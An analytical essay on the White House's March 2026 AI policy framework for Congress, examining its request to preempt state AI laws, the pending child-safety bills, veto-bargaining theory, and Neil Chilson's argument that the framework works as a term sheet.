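# The case for the White House's March 2026 AI framework as a term sheet for Congress

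## What the White House asked Congress to do in March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of recommendations to the US Congress, which the Trump administration released on 20 March 2026. Its seven sections describe what the administration wants in federal AI law, on subjects from child safety to electricity bills. The most disputed request, in the last section, is for Congress to override many state AI laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, defends the framework as a term sheet, a short document in which one side of a deal states its main terms before anyone drafts the contract.

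### Why only Congress could grant the request

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains a clause that explicitly overrides state law. It is implied when courts infer it from a statute's structure and purpose, either because federal rules already cover the whole field or because a state law conflicts with them. Congress has used preemption for decades in banking, air transport, medicines and car safety. Supporters usually cite the benefits of uniform rules and federal expertise, while opponents cite the value of letting states experiment and answer to their own voters. Both sides have repeated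 their arguments in the debate over AI.

Judges deciding a preemption case ask what Congress intended, and they look first at the statute's text. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' "police powers", their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, unless it made that purpose plain. Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied this presumption unevenly, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording of the preemption clause and on its carve-outs, the kinds of state law that it expressly leaves in force.

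A president cannot override state AI laws alone. An executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, but it cannot cancel a state statute, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but generally only where Congress has given them the authority. No statute clearly gives any agency that authority over AI in general, so the administration kept returning to Congress to seek preemption of state AI laws.

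### Two defeats and an executive order

House Republicans first tried to stop states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year moratorium in President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which passed the House. The Senate's version was milder in form. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025) describes how a compromise then failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed with the Commerce Committee chair, Ted Cruz, to cut the ban to five years and let states keep regulating matters such as child safety online if their rules put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A day later Blackburn dropped the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment, with only Thom Tillis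 of North Carolina voting against it.

That count overstates the size of the revolt. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that a handful of Republican dissenters were enough to defeat the moratorium, because the party's majority was slim and every Democrat opposed the measure. Blackburn's stated reason is still relevant after the vote. She said she would not block state laws until Congress had passed its own protections, and she named children's online safety and privacy, neither of which the moratorium protected.

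Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump publicly joined them in November, demanding "one Federal Standard". In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the provision. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* described this proposal, too, as one that would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules.

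Trump then acted without Congress, as far as a president can. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of it consists of instructions to federal agencies:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.
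- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require a model to alter truthful outputs.

Bullock doubted that much of this would survive in court. The communications statute covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. As far as he could tell, the trade commission had never used its deception power to preempt state consumer protection or civil rights law. He thought the threat to funding was the most likely to change what states do, because smaller states with large rural populations need the broadband money and might drop AI bills to keep it. The agencies were also slow. Several tasks were due on 11 March 2026, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department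 had met the deadline, by creating its task force on 9 January.

The framework originated in Section 8 of the order, where Trump told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that preempts conflicting state laws. He set no deadline, but he told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. All three exceptions reappear in the framework, the first in narrower form. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that both men had supported the failed moratorium.

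### The seven sections

The White House's first requests concern children. It wants Congress to give parents tools to manage privacy settings, screen time and the content their children see. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. They would also have to check users' ages by "commercially reasonable" means, such as parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for a child's age and nobody has to upload an identity card or a face scan. The White House also wants Congress to affirm that existing child privacy law applies to AI. This is a limited step, since current federal limits on data collection protect only children under 13 and, as Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* notes, the administration did not ask to extend them. It also did not specify what the safety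 features should be.

Child safety had not been central to the administration's AI policy before. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, suggests that the White House may have put it first to acknowledge an issue that both parties care about, or to make preemption easier to accept by placing popular proposals ahead of it. Both explanations could be true, and Blackburn's objection the previous summer would have been a reason for either.

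The second section, on communities, is mostly about electricity. The White House asks Congress to make sure that households do not pay more for electricity because of new data centers. This would turn a voluntary promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge that the White House announced on 4 March 2026, into law. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) lists the pledge's signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The White House also asks for faster federal permits so that developers can build or buy generating capacity on their own sites. It wants stronger law enforcement against AI-enabled scams, and grants, tax incentives and technical help for small businesses that adopt AI.

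In the same section, the White House also asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can do, and that they plan for any dangers in consultation with the companies that build them. The White House mentions frontier models by name only here, and CSET observes that their risks are not a major focus. The White House does not ask for mandatory testing or for public reporting by developers.

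On intellectual property, the White House mostly writes that Congress "should consider" measures, which is weaker than the "should establish" or "should require" it uses elsewhere. It asks Congress to consider letting authors, artists and publishers bargain collectively with AI companies over payment, with protection from antitrust suits for doing so. It also asks Congress to consider a federal right against unauthorized AI-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting.

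In the free speech section, the White House asks Congress to stop federal officials from pressing technology companies to remove or change content for partisan reasons, a practice known as jawboning, and to give Americans a means of redress when an agency does it. CSET suggests that the purpose may be to bind later presidents as well as this one, since a successor could quickly revoke an executive order but could not repeal a law.

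The main request in the innovation section is for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules and government supervision. Cruz had already introduced a sandbox bill in autumn 2025 that would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. The White House also asks Congress to fund converting federal datasets into formats suitable for training AI models. The workforce section, the mildest of the seven, recommends adding AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programs, studying how AI changes the tasks within jobs, and supporting land-grant institutions, the public universities that Congress first endowed with federal land.

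The White House also asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase close to the one in the abandoned Blackburn–Cruz compromise. States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models. The White House's press release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists six numbered objectives and then presents preemption separately, as a condition on all of them: the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States".

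### What Congress was to leave alone

In several of its recommendations, the White House asked Congress for restraint. Most plainly, it said Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI within their own sectors, alongside industry-led standards. It also said that in protecting children, Congress should avoid vague standards about permissible content and "open-ended liability", because these could lead to lawsuits.

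The framework covers copyright in the most detail. AI companies train their models on large quantities of copyrighted text, images and music, and courts are deciding whether that is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The administration says such training is lawful but acknowledges that others disagree. It asks Congress not to influence the courts' decision, and says that even a law on collective licensing should not address when a company needs a license. This limits the value of the licensing proposal to writers and artists, since a company that expects to win in court has less reason to bargain.

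These restraints also affect what preemption would mean. If states may not regulate AI development and Congress creates no new body to do so, either existing agencies will regulate it or nobody will. CSET infers from the administration's light-touch approach that it would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and then not regulate it federally either. The framework does not fully settle this. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which implies some burden, and national security agencies would at least study frontier models. But it does not specify what the standard would require of the companies that build them.

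### Legal status and timetable

The framework has no legal force. It is not a regulation or an executive order, and it does not instruct federal agencies to do anything. State AI laws were the same on 21 March 2026 as they had been on 19 March. Months before the framework existed, Bullock had rated its chances as poor because Congress rarely passes legislation even when a president supports it, and the White House had already backed several preemption proposals without success.

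Kratsios was more hopeful. On the eve of publication, he told Fox News that he wanted the law passed "this year", "as fast as we can". He expected support from both parties. He and Sacks had spent the preceding weeks talking to lawmakers, including the Republican leaders of both chambers, and the House leaders endorsed the framework on the day it appeared. The press release mentioned working with Congress "in the coming months" on a bill the president could sign. Six months later, CBS News ran the headline *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, and some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

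## Why Neil Chilson calls the framework a term sheet

Neil Chilson says critics called the framework empty as soon as it appeared. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, published in Tech Policy Press on 8 April, Chilson (2026) replied that they had misjudged what kind of document it was. The article openly advocates light regulation. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. The Federalist Society's biography, *Neil Chilson*, lists him as a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and an adviser to its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen. He later held research posts at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* describes his work there as removing obstacles to innovation.

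### The argument and its map of bills

Set out in steps, with one that he leaves unstated, the argument is this:

1. Parties to a complicated deal often begin by sharing term sheets that outline what they want.
2. Congress is negotiating over AI law, and the framework is President Trump's term sheet for that negotiation.
3. Each of the framework's seven sections takes a side in a dispute on which members of Congress already have bills.
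4. A document that takes sides in live disputes has substance, whatever its length.
5. So the framework has substance, and critics who see only four thin pages have missed the point.

The fourth step is unstated, but few people would dispute it. The third needs checking. A term sheet can be vague, and calling a vague document a term sheet doesn't improve it, so the defense depends on whether the White House actually took sides. Chilson thinks it did so almost everywhere. He writes that "nearly every line is doing real work", and that people who have not followed committee markups and staff negotiations can easily miss this.

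Chilson concedes that the four-page framework will not produce a law by itself, but he thinks it could shape Washington's approach to AI for many years if Congress is willing "to follow the President's lead". That phrase fits badly with the rest of his argument, because the other party to a term sheet is supposed to bargain over it.

Chilson names five bills. Three concern child safety: the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) and the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (the KIDS Act). The other two concern intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to learn whether a developer trained a model on their work. He names no bill on preemption, only a debate over "whether America has one AI market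 or fifty". One was pending, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters* describes as an attempt to set national rules and limit the growth of state regulation.

For the other four sections, Chilson names subjects but no specific bills, though bills existed there too. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, list several on fraud and faked images, including the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act. Chilson is right that the White House was writing about subjects Congress was already working on.

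The White House can address a bill's subject without taking a side on the bill, however, as the two intellectual property bills show. It asked Congress to consider a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas, which a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act could fairly count as support. On training data, it asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts and did not mention disclosure. A sponsor of the TRAIN Act could cite the framework's sentence on fair use and argue that a subpoena leaves the question to the judges. An opponent could cite the same sentence and answer that the subpoenaed records would be used in the lawsuits and affect their outcome.

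### Three child-safety bills

Child safety is a generous test of the claim because Crossan and colleagues judge those recommendations the most detailed in the framework. COPPA 2.0, the simplest of the three bills, would update a 1998 law that restricts what online services may collect from children under 13. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the bill extends those restrictions to 13- to 16-year-olds unless they consent. It would also ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and give users an "Eraser Button" to delete what a company holds on a young person, according to the Office of Sen. Bill Cassidy's *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026, fifteen days before the framework came out.

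KOSA deals with the design of online platforms. Marsha Blackburn, who led the Senate vote against the state-law moratorium, sponsors it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Its central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. The Senate text, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), would make platforms use "reasonable care" when they design and introduce features, so that they prevent or reduce certain harms to minors.

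The KIDS Act is a House package from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. *The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act* (2026), a section-by-section summary from Guthrie's office dated 3 March, describes the measures it combined. The package would require pornography sites to verify ages and bar platforms from offering disappearing messages to users under 17. Chatbots would have to tell minors that they are AI systems, give them crisis hotline information and never claim to be licensed professionals. The package also contained a House version of KOSA that replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address listed harms.

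Two of Chilson's three bills are partly rival versions of the same bill, and the House and Senate disagreed over which version to pass. If the White House took a side, readers should be able to tell from the framework which version it preferred.

### What the framework settles among them

The White House took a clear position on age checks, but it matched none of the three bills. It wants AI services to check users' ages if minors are likely to use them, and it would accept a parent's word as proof. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) provides only for a study of age verification. The KIDS Act requires verification from pornography sites, but Bernard (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 in the package the House later passed expressly state that they do not require it. The White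 House was therefore asking for a new duty on a kind of product that the older bills were not written for. A drafter would know that parental attestation is enough, but would still have to decide which services minors are "likely" to use and what a service must do once it learns that a user is twelve.

In the second relevant bullet, the White House warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability". A lobbyist for the platforms would plausibly read this as opposition to the duty of care, since a court decides afterwards what counted as reasonable. But the White House never mentions a duty of care, and KOSA's sponsors can answer that their duty applies to design features and a list of specified harms, so it neither regulates content nor leaves liability open-ended. Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn had published a much larger AI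 bill that would put a duty of care on chatbot developers and create new rights for individuals to sue. The law firm Steptoe contrasts that bill with the White House's warning about litigation. The two do differ in tone and direction, but a committee lawyer could not tell from that difference whether to delete KOSA's duty of care.

Under the third bullet, Congress should not stop states from enforcing their "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even where AI generated the material. That protects a criminal statute that applies to everyone, but it leaves open whether a state may keep a law written specifically for social media or chatbots, which is what the chambers were arguing about. As Bernard describes it, the March KIDS Act would have preempted state laws on similar subjects. The text that reached the House floor in June left more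 protective state laws alone. Guthrie could have defended either text as consistent with the framework.

The bullets do not address one connection between liability and state law. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected to the March bill, arguing that a state negligence suit depends on the company owing the child a duty. If a federal statute left that duty out, companies could argue that a state-law duty conflicts with the statute, and the suit would fail even though state negligence law was still in force. The bill the House passed in June expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law. By AAJ's reasoning, such a clause would not help, because without a duty there would be no tort claim to preserve. Bernard cites an Axios report that critics still expected the bill to make suits over design features harder.

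The White House took no position on two more disputes. The first is how much a company must know before it has to treat a user as a minor. The March bill required actual knowledge or "willful disregard". The Congressional Research Service explains that to find willful disregard, a court would probably want evidence that the company thought the user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Under the looser "should have known" test, it is enough that a reasonably diligent company would have found out. A platform that never asks about age is therefore much safer under the March bill's test. The framework does not mention the question, although mandatory age checks would make it matter less for AI services. The second dispute, the main one in COPPA 2.0, is whether to protect teenagers as well as younger children, which the White House did not request.

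### What Congress did with the child-safety bills

If the framework had guided members of Congress, their bills should have moved towards it. The House's retreat from the duty of care isn't evidence that they did, because Guthrie's summary had already described the weaker version on 3 March. After the framework appeared, Guthrie negotiated a new text with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. They replaced the "willful disregard" test with "should have known" in most of the package, added a version of COPPA 2.0 and narrowed the preemption of state law. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies not to assume that the new text would create a single national standard. These changes mostly favored more regulation and more room for the states, even though the White House had warned about lawsuits and discordant state rules.

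The need for votes in the House explains the changes better. Bernard suggests that Guthrie and Pallone may have wanted a text both could support because the Republican majority was so thin and technology companies might lobby against the bill. The Congressional Record's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* shows that Guthrie brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, so he could not have passed it with Republican votes alone. It passed on 29 June by 267 to 117.

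The Senate Commerce Committee kept the duty of care in the amended KOSA it approved by voice vote on 5 August. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) presented the vote as a victory for that provision in particular.

One report from those months supports Chilson. Bernard, citing Politico, writes that in June the White House was working with Blackburn on a Senate package that would include both KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. The administration was thus trying to advance two of the five bills on Chilson's April map, so he had picked the right disputes. The same report makes it harder to treat the liability bullet as a firm position, since the administration was now working with the best-known defender of the duty of care. Trump's staff may have hoped to talk Blackburn out of the duty of care or may not have minded it much, and the framework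 is compatible with both explanations.

### What a term sheet does in business

Vagueness of this kind is not always a defect in a commercial term sheet. Smith and Watson (2013), in *Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith May Mean More Than You Think*, explain that such documents let the parties to a complex negotiation deal with the main issues before they get caught up in details. A company buying another might agree on the price and form of payment in two pages and leave the warranties to a two-hundred-page contract. The parties usually write on the term sheet that it does not bind them. According to Cahill's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc* (2013), a law firm's note on a leading case, they do this because neither party wants contractual obligations until a formal agreement contains every term.

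That case, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in May 2013, shows how a non-binding term sheet can still cost a company money. SIGA Technologies, a biodefense company, had a promising smallpox drug but too little money to develop it. It negotiated a term sheet for a license with PharmAthene, another biodefense company, that included figures for PharmAthene's payments and a division of the profits. Nobody signed the term sheet, and a footer on each page marked the terms as non-binding. The companies then decided to merge, and they agreed in the merger agreement that if the merger did not go through, they would negotiate a license in good faith in accordance with the term sheet.

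Before the merger closed, the drug did well in development and attracted large federal grants. SIGA no longer needed a partner, so it ended the merger and proposed a license on very different terms. Under the proposal, PharmAthene's payments rose from $16 million to $335 million, according to Quimbee's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, and PharmAthene sued.

The court held that a promise to negotiate in good faith in accordance with a term sheet is enforceable. According to Justia's *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc* (2013), a trial judge who finds that the parties would have reached a deal but for one side's bad faith may award expectation damages, the money the deal would have brought the injured party. The justices sent the case back to the lower court, which awarded such damages, and they affirmed the award in December 2015.

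The footer on SIGA's unsigned term sheet served its purpose, since no court held that the sheet itself was a license. SIGA lost because of a separate promise in a contract it had signed. Without that promise, it could have raised its price twentyfold and abandoned the deal.

Congress has not promised to negotiate with the president in good faith. Under the Constitution, the president recommends measures to Congress, but Congress has no obligation to negotiate over them. A committee chair could rewrite the framework's liability recommendation as thoroughly as SIGA rewrote its payment terms without breaching any duty to the White House. Trump is also free to sign a bill that ignores half of his recommendations or veto one that follows them all.

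A smaller difference is that SIGA and PharmAthene worked out their term sheet together, so it recorded terms both could accept, while the framework records what one side wants. Chilson's definition covers this case, because he describes term sheets as documents in which parties outline their wishes. CSET does not share his enthusiasm, but it similarly reads the framework as the opening move in a negotiation between the administration and both parties in Congress. It expects positions to shift and thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the framework as it stands.

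### How terms that bind nobody can change a bill

The president has a veto in place of a contract. The veto affects far more than the bills it kills, and Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) explains why with a simple model. Congress proposes a bill. The president signs or vetoes it, and after a veto the existing law stays in place unless Congress can override him. Each side judges a bill only by how close it comes to the policy that side likes best.

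On a hypothetical scale of federal duties on AI developers, current law is 0 and higher numbers mean heavier duties. The president's ideal is 1, so he will sign anything up to 2, which is as far from his ideal as current law is. Congress wants 5. If Congress knows all this and cannot override a veto, it passes 2 and he signs. The possibility of a veto has lowered the bill from 5 to 2, even though no veto occurs. This is why Cameron and McCarty warn against concluding from the rarity of vetoes that the power is weak.

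The president, however, gains nothing in this example. He is as well off at 2 as he was at 0, so Congress takes the whole benefit of the deal. If he could persuade Congress that his ideal was 0.5, and that he would therefore refuse anything above 1, Congress would pass 1, which is what he actually wants. He therefore has a reason to sound more hostile to regulation than he is. Members of Congress know this, so they have a reason to discount what he says.

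*Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) shows how a president's talk can influence a bill, using a game in which only he knows his preferences and he can say anything without penalty before Congress writes the bill. The game has only two kinds of equilibrium, or patterns of behavior that neither side would gain by leaving. In one, Congress ignores the talk and passes the same bill whatever he says. In the other, Congress learns from his message only whether he will accept the bill it likes best or might veto it, and if he might veto it, Congress offers a compromise. He can therefore win one compromise by talking, but he can't win larger concessions by making stronger threats.

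The invented scale can show how a veto threat can stay credible even when the president is tempted to bluff. Suppose Congress is unsure of the president's ideal and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is 1, a 10% chance that it is 3 and a 40% chance that it is 4. If he says nothing, Congress does best to pass a bill at 5. He signs it half the time and vetoes it half the time, which leaves duties at 0, so Congress misses its goal by 2.5 points on average. He would be sure to sign a bill at 2, but that would miss by 3 every time.

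Now suppose the president speaks first. A president whose ideal is 4 prefers a bill at 5 to one at 2, so he says he will sign. A president whose ideal is 1 threatens a veto and means it. A president whose ideal is 3 would sign a bill at 5, but he bluffs with a veto threat because he prefers 2. When Congress hears a threat, it puts the chance that the threat is sincere at five in six. A bill at 5 would then miss Congress's ideal by more than 4 points on average, so Congress passes 2. The bluff works only because most presidents who would make that threat are sincere.

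In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) work through a similar case and point out that the threat carries information only if there was some chance the president would have accepted Congress's favorite bill. If everyone already knows he would reject it, they learn nothing when he says so. Chilson describes Trump as having favored a "pro-innovation" approach to AI since the first term, so few members of Congress can have learned much from the passages that oppose new regulators and open-ended liability. The passages in which Trump accepted regulation, such as age checks and mandatory safety features for services that minors use, should have changed their expectations. On this model, those passages are the most useful part of the term sheet, even if the White House cared more about other parts.

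Cameron and colleagues also tested the theory on 443 bills that Congress sent to presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress gave up everything the president had objected to on 10 of those bills, some of it on 63 and nothing on the other 33. The researchers deliberately included every vetoed bill of any importance, and all 33 failures come from that group, so the count probably understates how often threats worked on bills that passed. But they left out bills that never passed, and most AI legislation had ended that way by the time of the framework.

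Their results also suggest that presidents treat their own demands as negotiable. After correcting for how they chose the bills, the researchers estimate that the president got some of what he had asked for and then signed the bill in 53% of cases with a veto threat. But they counted only statements that announced or clearly implied a veto, so the framework would not have qualified. It lists things that Congress "should" and "should not" do but never mentions a veto. The closest thing to a condition is the press release's statement that the framework can succeed only if it applies uniformly across the country.

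A veto threat would also have been more effective in the House than in the Senate. According to the Record, 76 senators have supported a duty of care for children online. Overriding a veto in a full Senate takes 67 votes, so a president would have had to rely on the House to block that duty. Matthews's model cannot represent this difference because it treats Congress as a single player. A later paper, *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, drops that assumption and no longer treats threats as cheap talk. With two chambers, a president's stated terms can help the one that already agrees with him. The White House's bullet warning about open-ended liability settles nothing, but House negotiators who want to keep the duty of care out of a final bill may still get some use from citing it.

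### Why a veto threat does not help with preemption

The argument so far concerns duties that Congress might impose and the president might refuse. With preemption, the president is the one who wants the law to change. Take another invented scale, on which 0 is the present situation, with no general federal preemption of state AI laws, and 10 would remove all of them. The president wants 8 and Congress wants 2. He can announce that he will veto anything below 6, but a veto would leave him with 0, which is further from his ideal than 2. Congress can therefore pass the bill it likes best and expect him to sign it. The result is the same whether his true ideal is 5, 8 or 10, so nothing he says about his ideal changes what Congress can pass.

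Promising to hold out for a better bill next year also doesn't help the president. Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo, whose model lets Congress make repeated offers and the president refuse each one. When both sides know each other's preferences, the offers are the same as in a single round. Holding out could help only if Congress were unsure how much the president wanted preemption, and by March 2026 the administration had backed it in a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order.

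On the first scale, where the president's ideal level of duties is 1 and his limit is 2, Congress has to offer him something in exchange for duties above 2. If preemption is worth three points to him, a bill that includes it could set duties as high as 5. Those duties would be three points further from his ideal than current law is, and preemption would exactly make up the loss. Congress could therefore get the duties it wanted if it was willing to grant preemption in return.

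Chilson's article describes the framework as this kind of trade. To critics who say that it takes power from the states "while offering nothing in return", he answers that they have ignored six of its seven sections. He also denies that it would strip the states of their ordinary powers or give AI companies immunity, and he cites a letter of support from more than thirty organizations. The six sections give Congress a reason to accept preemption only where it could not get the same things without it. In June the House passed chatbot rules and privacy protections for teenagers without the broad preemption that the White House wanted, in a bill that left stronger state laws in force.

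## Which state laws would go, which would stay, and who would be liable

In the trade that Chilson describes, states lose power over AI companies, especially over how those companies develop their models, and the public gets federal protections in return. Michael Kratsios, who helped prepare the framework, described it similarly at a conference on 25 March, five days after its release. He said the administration could not have preemption "without other stuff attached to it" and that "it has to be a give and take with both", according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026).

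Kratsios counted two things as the "give": new federal policy on popular subjects such as child safety and electricity bills, and the powers that states would keep. His example of the second was a state government's freedom to buy whatever AI it likes. States already have that freedom, so keeping it limits what they lose but gives them nothing new. Anything they gain from the deal has to come from the federal protections.

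Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who had voted against the 2025 moratorium, liked both parts. At the same event he welcomed a proposal that called for a federal standard and did not just "say no to a bunch of state laws". He also believed, perhaps too optimistically, that it would protect state child-safety laws, which he wanted to keep "no matter what".

### The terms of the preemption clause

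After its request to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", the White House lists what states should keep:

- their traditional police powers to enforce laws of general applicability, against AI developers as well as users, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers"
- zoning laws and other authority over where AI infrastructure goes
- rules on a state's own use of AI, both in purchasing and in services such as policing and public schools

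Under a separate heading it lists what states should not be allowed to do:

- regulate AI development
- "unduly burden" Americans' use of AI for an activity that "would be lawful if performed without AI"
- "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models"

The White House does not explain which of the two lists prevails when they conflict. A state that sued an AI developer under its fraud statute would be enforcing a general law, as the framework permits, but it might also be penalizing the developer for a customer's conduct, which the framework would prohibit. It is also unclear whether Congress should preempt all state laws regulating AI development or only those that impose an undue burden. The general request for preemption covers only burdensome laws, but the ban on regulating development has no such limit.

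"Undue burden" is a familiar phrase in constitutional law, though not in preemption statutes. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* traces it to the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under its *Pike* test, a court weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against the law's local benefits. The White House's version replaces the burden on interstate commerce with the burden on AI, so a law could fail for slowing the adoption of AI even if it left interstate trade unharmed. It also does not mention local benefits, so a judge would have nothing to weigh the burden against.

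That second criticism may go slightly too far. Whether a burden is "undue" depends on what it is weighed against, so a judge could read the word as allowing a court to consider a law's benefits. But the one consideration the White House names favors preemption, since it says state laws must not "act contrary to" the national strategy of global AI dominance.

The clause on lawful activities is hard to apply. Setting prices is lawful, but Just Security points out that competitors who feed their private data into a shared pricing algorithm can coordinate at a speed and scale that antitrust law was not written for. A state law against such algorithms would burden the use of AI for a lawful activity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) raises the question of whether a milder rule would be an undue burden. California makes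 businesses disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot, though a business may talk to its customers without AI.

Kratsios has interpreted the clause more broadly than its wording supports. Kraus (2026) reports in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that an interviewer asked Kratsios about a New York bill on chatbots that practice law or other licensed professions without a license. Kratsios suggested that the administration would want to preempt state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole lines of business. But a person who gives legal advice without a license is already breaking the law, so the activity would not be "lawful if performed without AI". Nevada and Illinois have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. Those laws should survive under the framework's wording, but they might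 not under Kratsios's interpretation.

### Two readings of "general applicability"

Most of the states' remaining power depends on the phrase "laws of general applicability". Kraus explains that lawyers sometimes use it for laws that cover a subject without being aimed at it. A general fraud statute qualifies because it covers a swindler who uses a chatbot as well as one who uses a telephone, but a statute on chatbot fraud does not. If the White House meant the phrase this way, Congress could preempt every state law aimed at AI, including those that protect children.

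The words "including particular laws to protect children" allow a more generous reading, in which states could also keep laws written specifically for children and AI. Hawley evidently read the framework that way, and so did Davis Wright Tremaine, whose lawyers took it as a sign that the administration considers child safety a proper subject for state AI regulation. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, because what follows "including" is normally an example of what comes before it. It also fits the White House's own example of such a law, the ban on child sexual abuse material. The best argument for the generous reading is that the child-safety exception in Trump's December order covered "State AI laws", which are by definition laws about AI.

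Some state laws enforce a general principle through a duty that applies only to software. Just Security gives the example of states that require employers to audit automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. The principle there is that employers may not discriminate. The White House does not say whether a court should look at the principle or the duty when deciding if such a law would remain in force.

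This uncertainty weakens one of Chilson's main points, that the carve-outs are "far more federalism-friendly than the Constitution requires". He is probably right about the law, at least for rules on private companies. Congress has wide power over interstate commerce, and when it uses that power, the Supremacy Clause does not require it to spare state fraud statutes or zoning codes. But almost any carve-out would exceed the Constitution's minimal requirements here, so the comparison does not help state legislators work out which laws would survive. On the narrow reading, the police-powers carve-out would save none of the AI laws that states have passed in the last few years.

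Davis Wright Tremaine calls the framework's preemption "modest" compared with the administration's earlier positions. It is milder than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. Kraus recalls that a near-final draft of that year's budget bill would have spared state rules on buying AI only if they streamlined purchasing in a way that helped adoption. The White House now asks Congress to leave state purchasing rules alone without that condition. On child safety, though, the framework is no more modest than the December order, and on the narrow reading it is less modest.

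### Frontier model laws in California and New York

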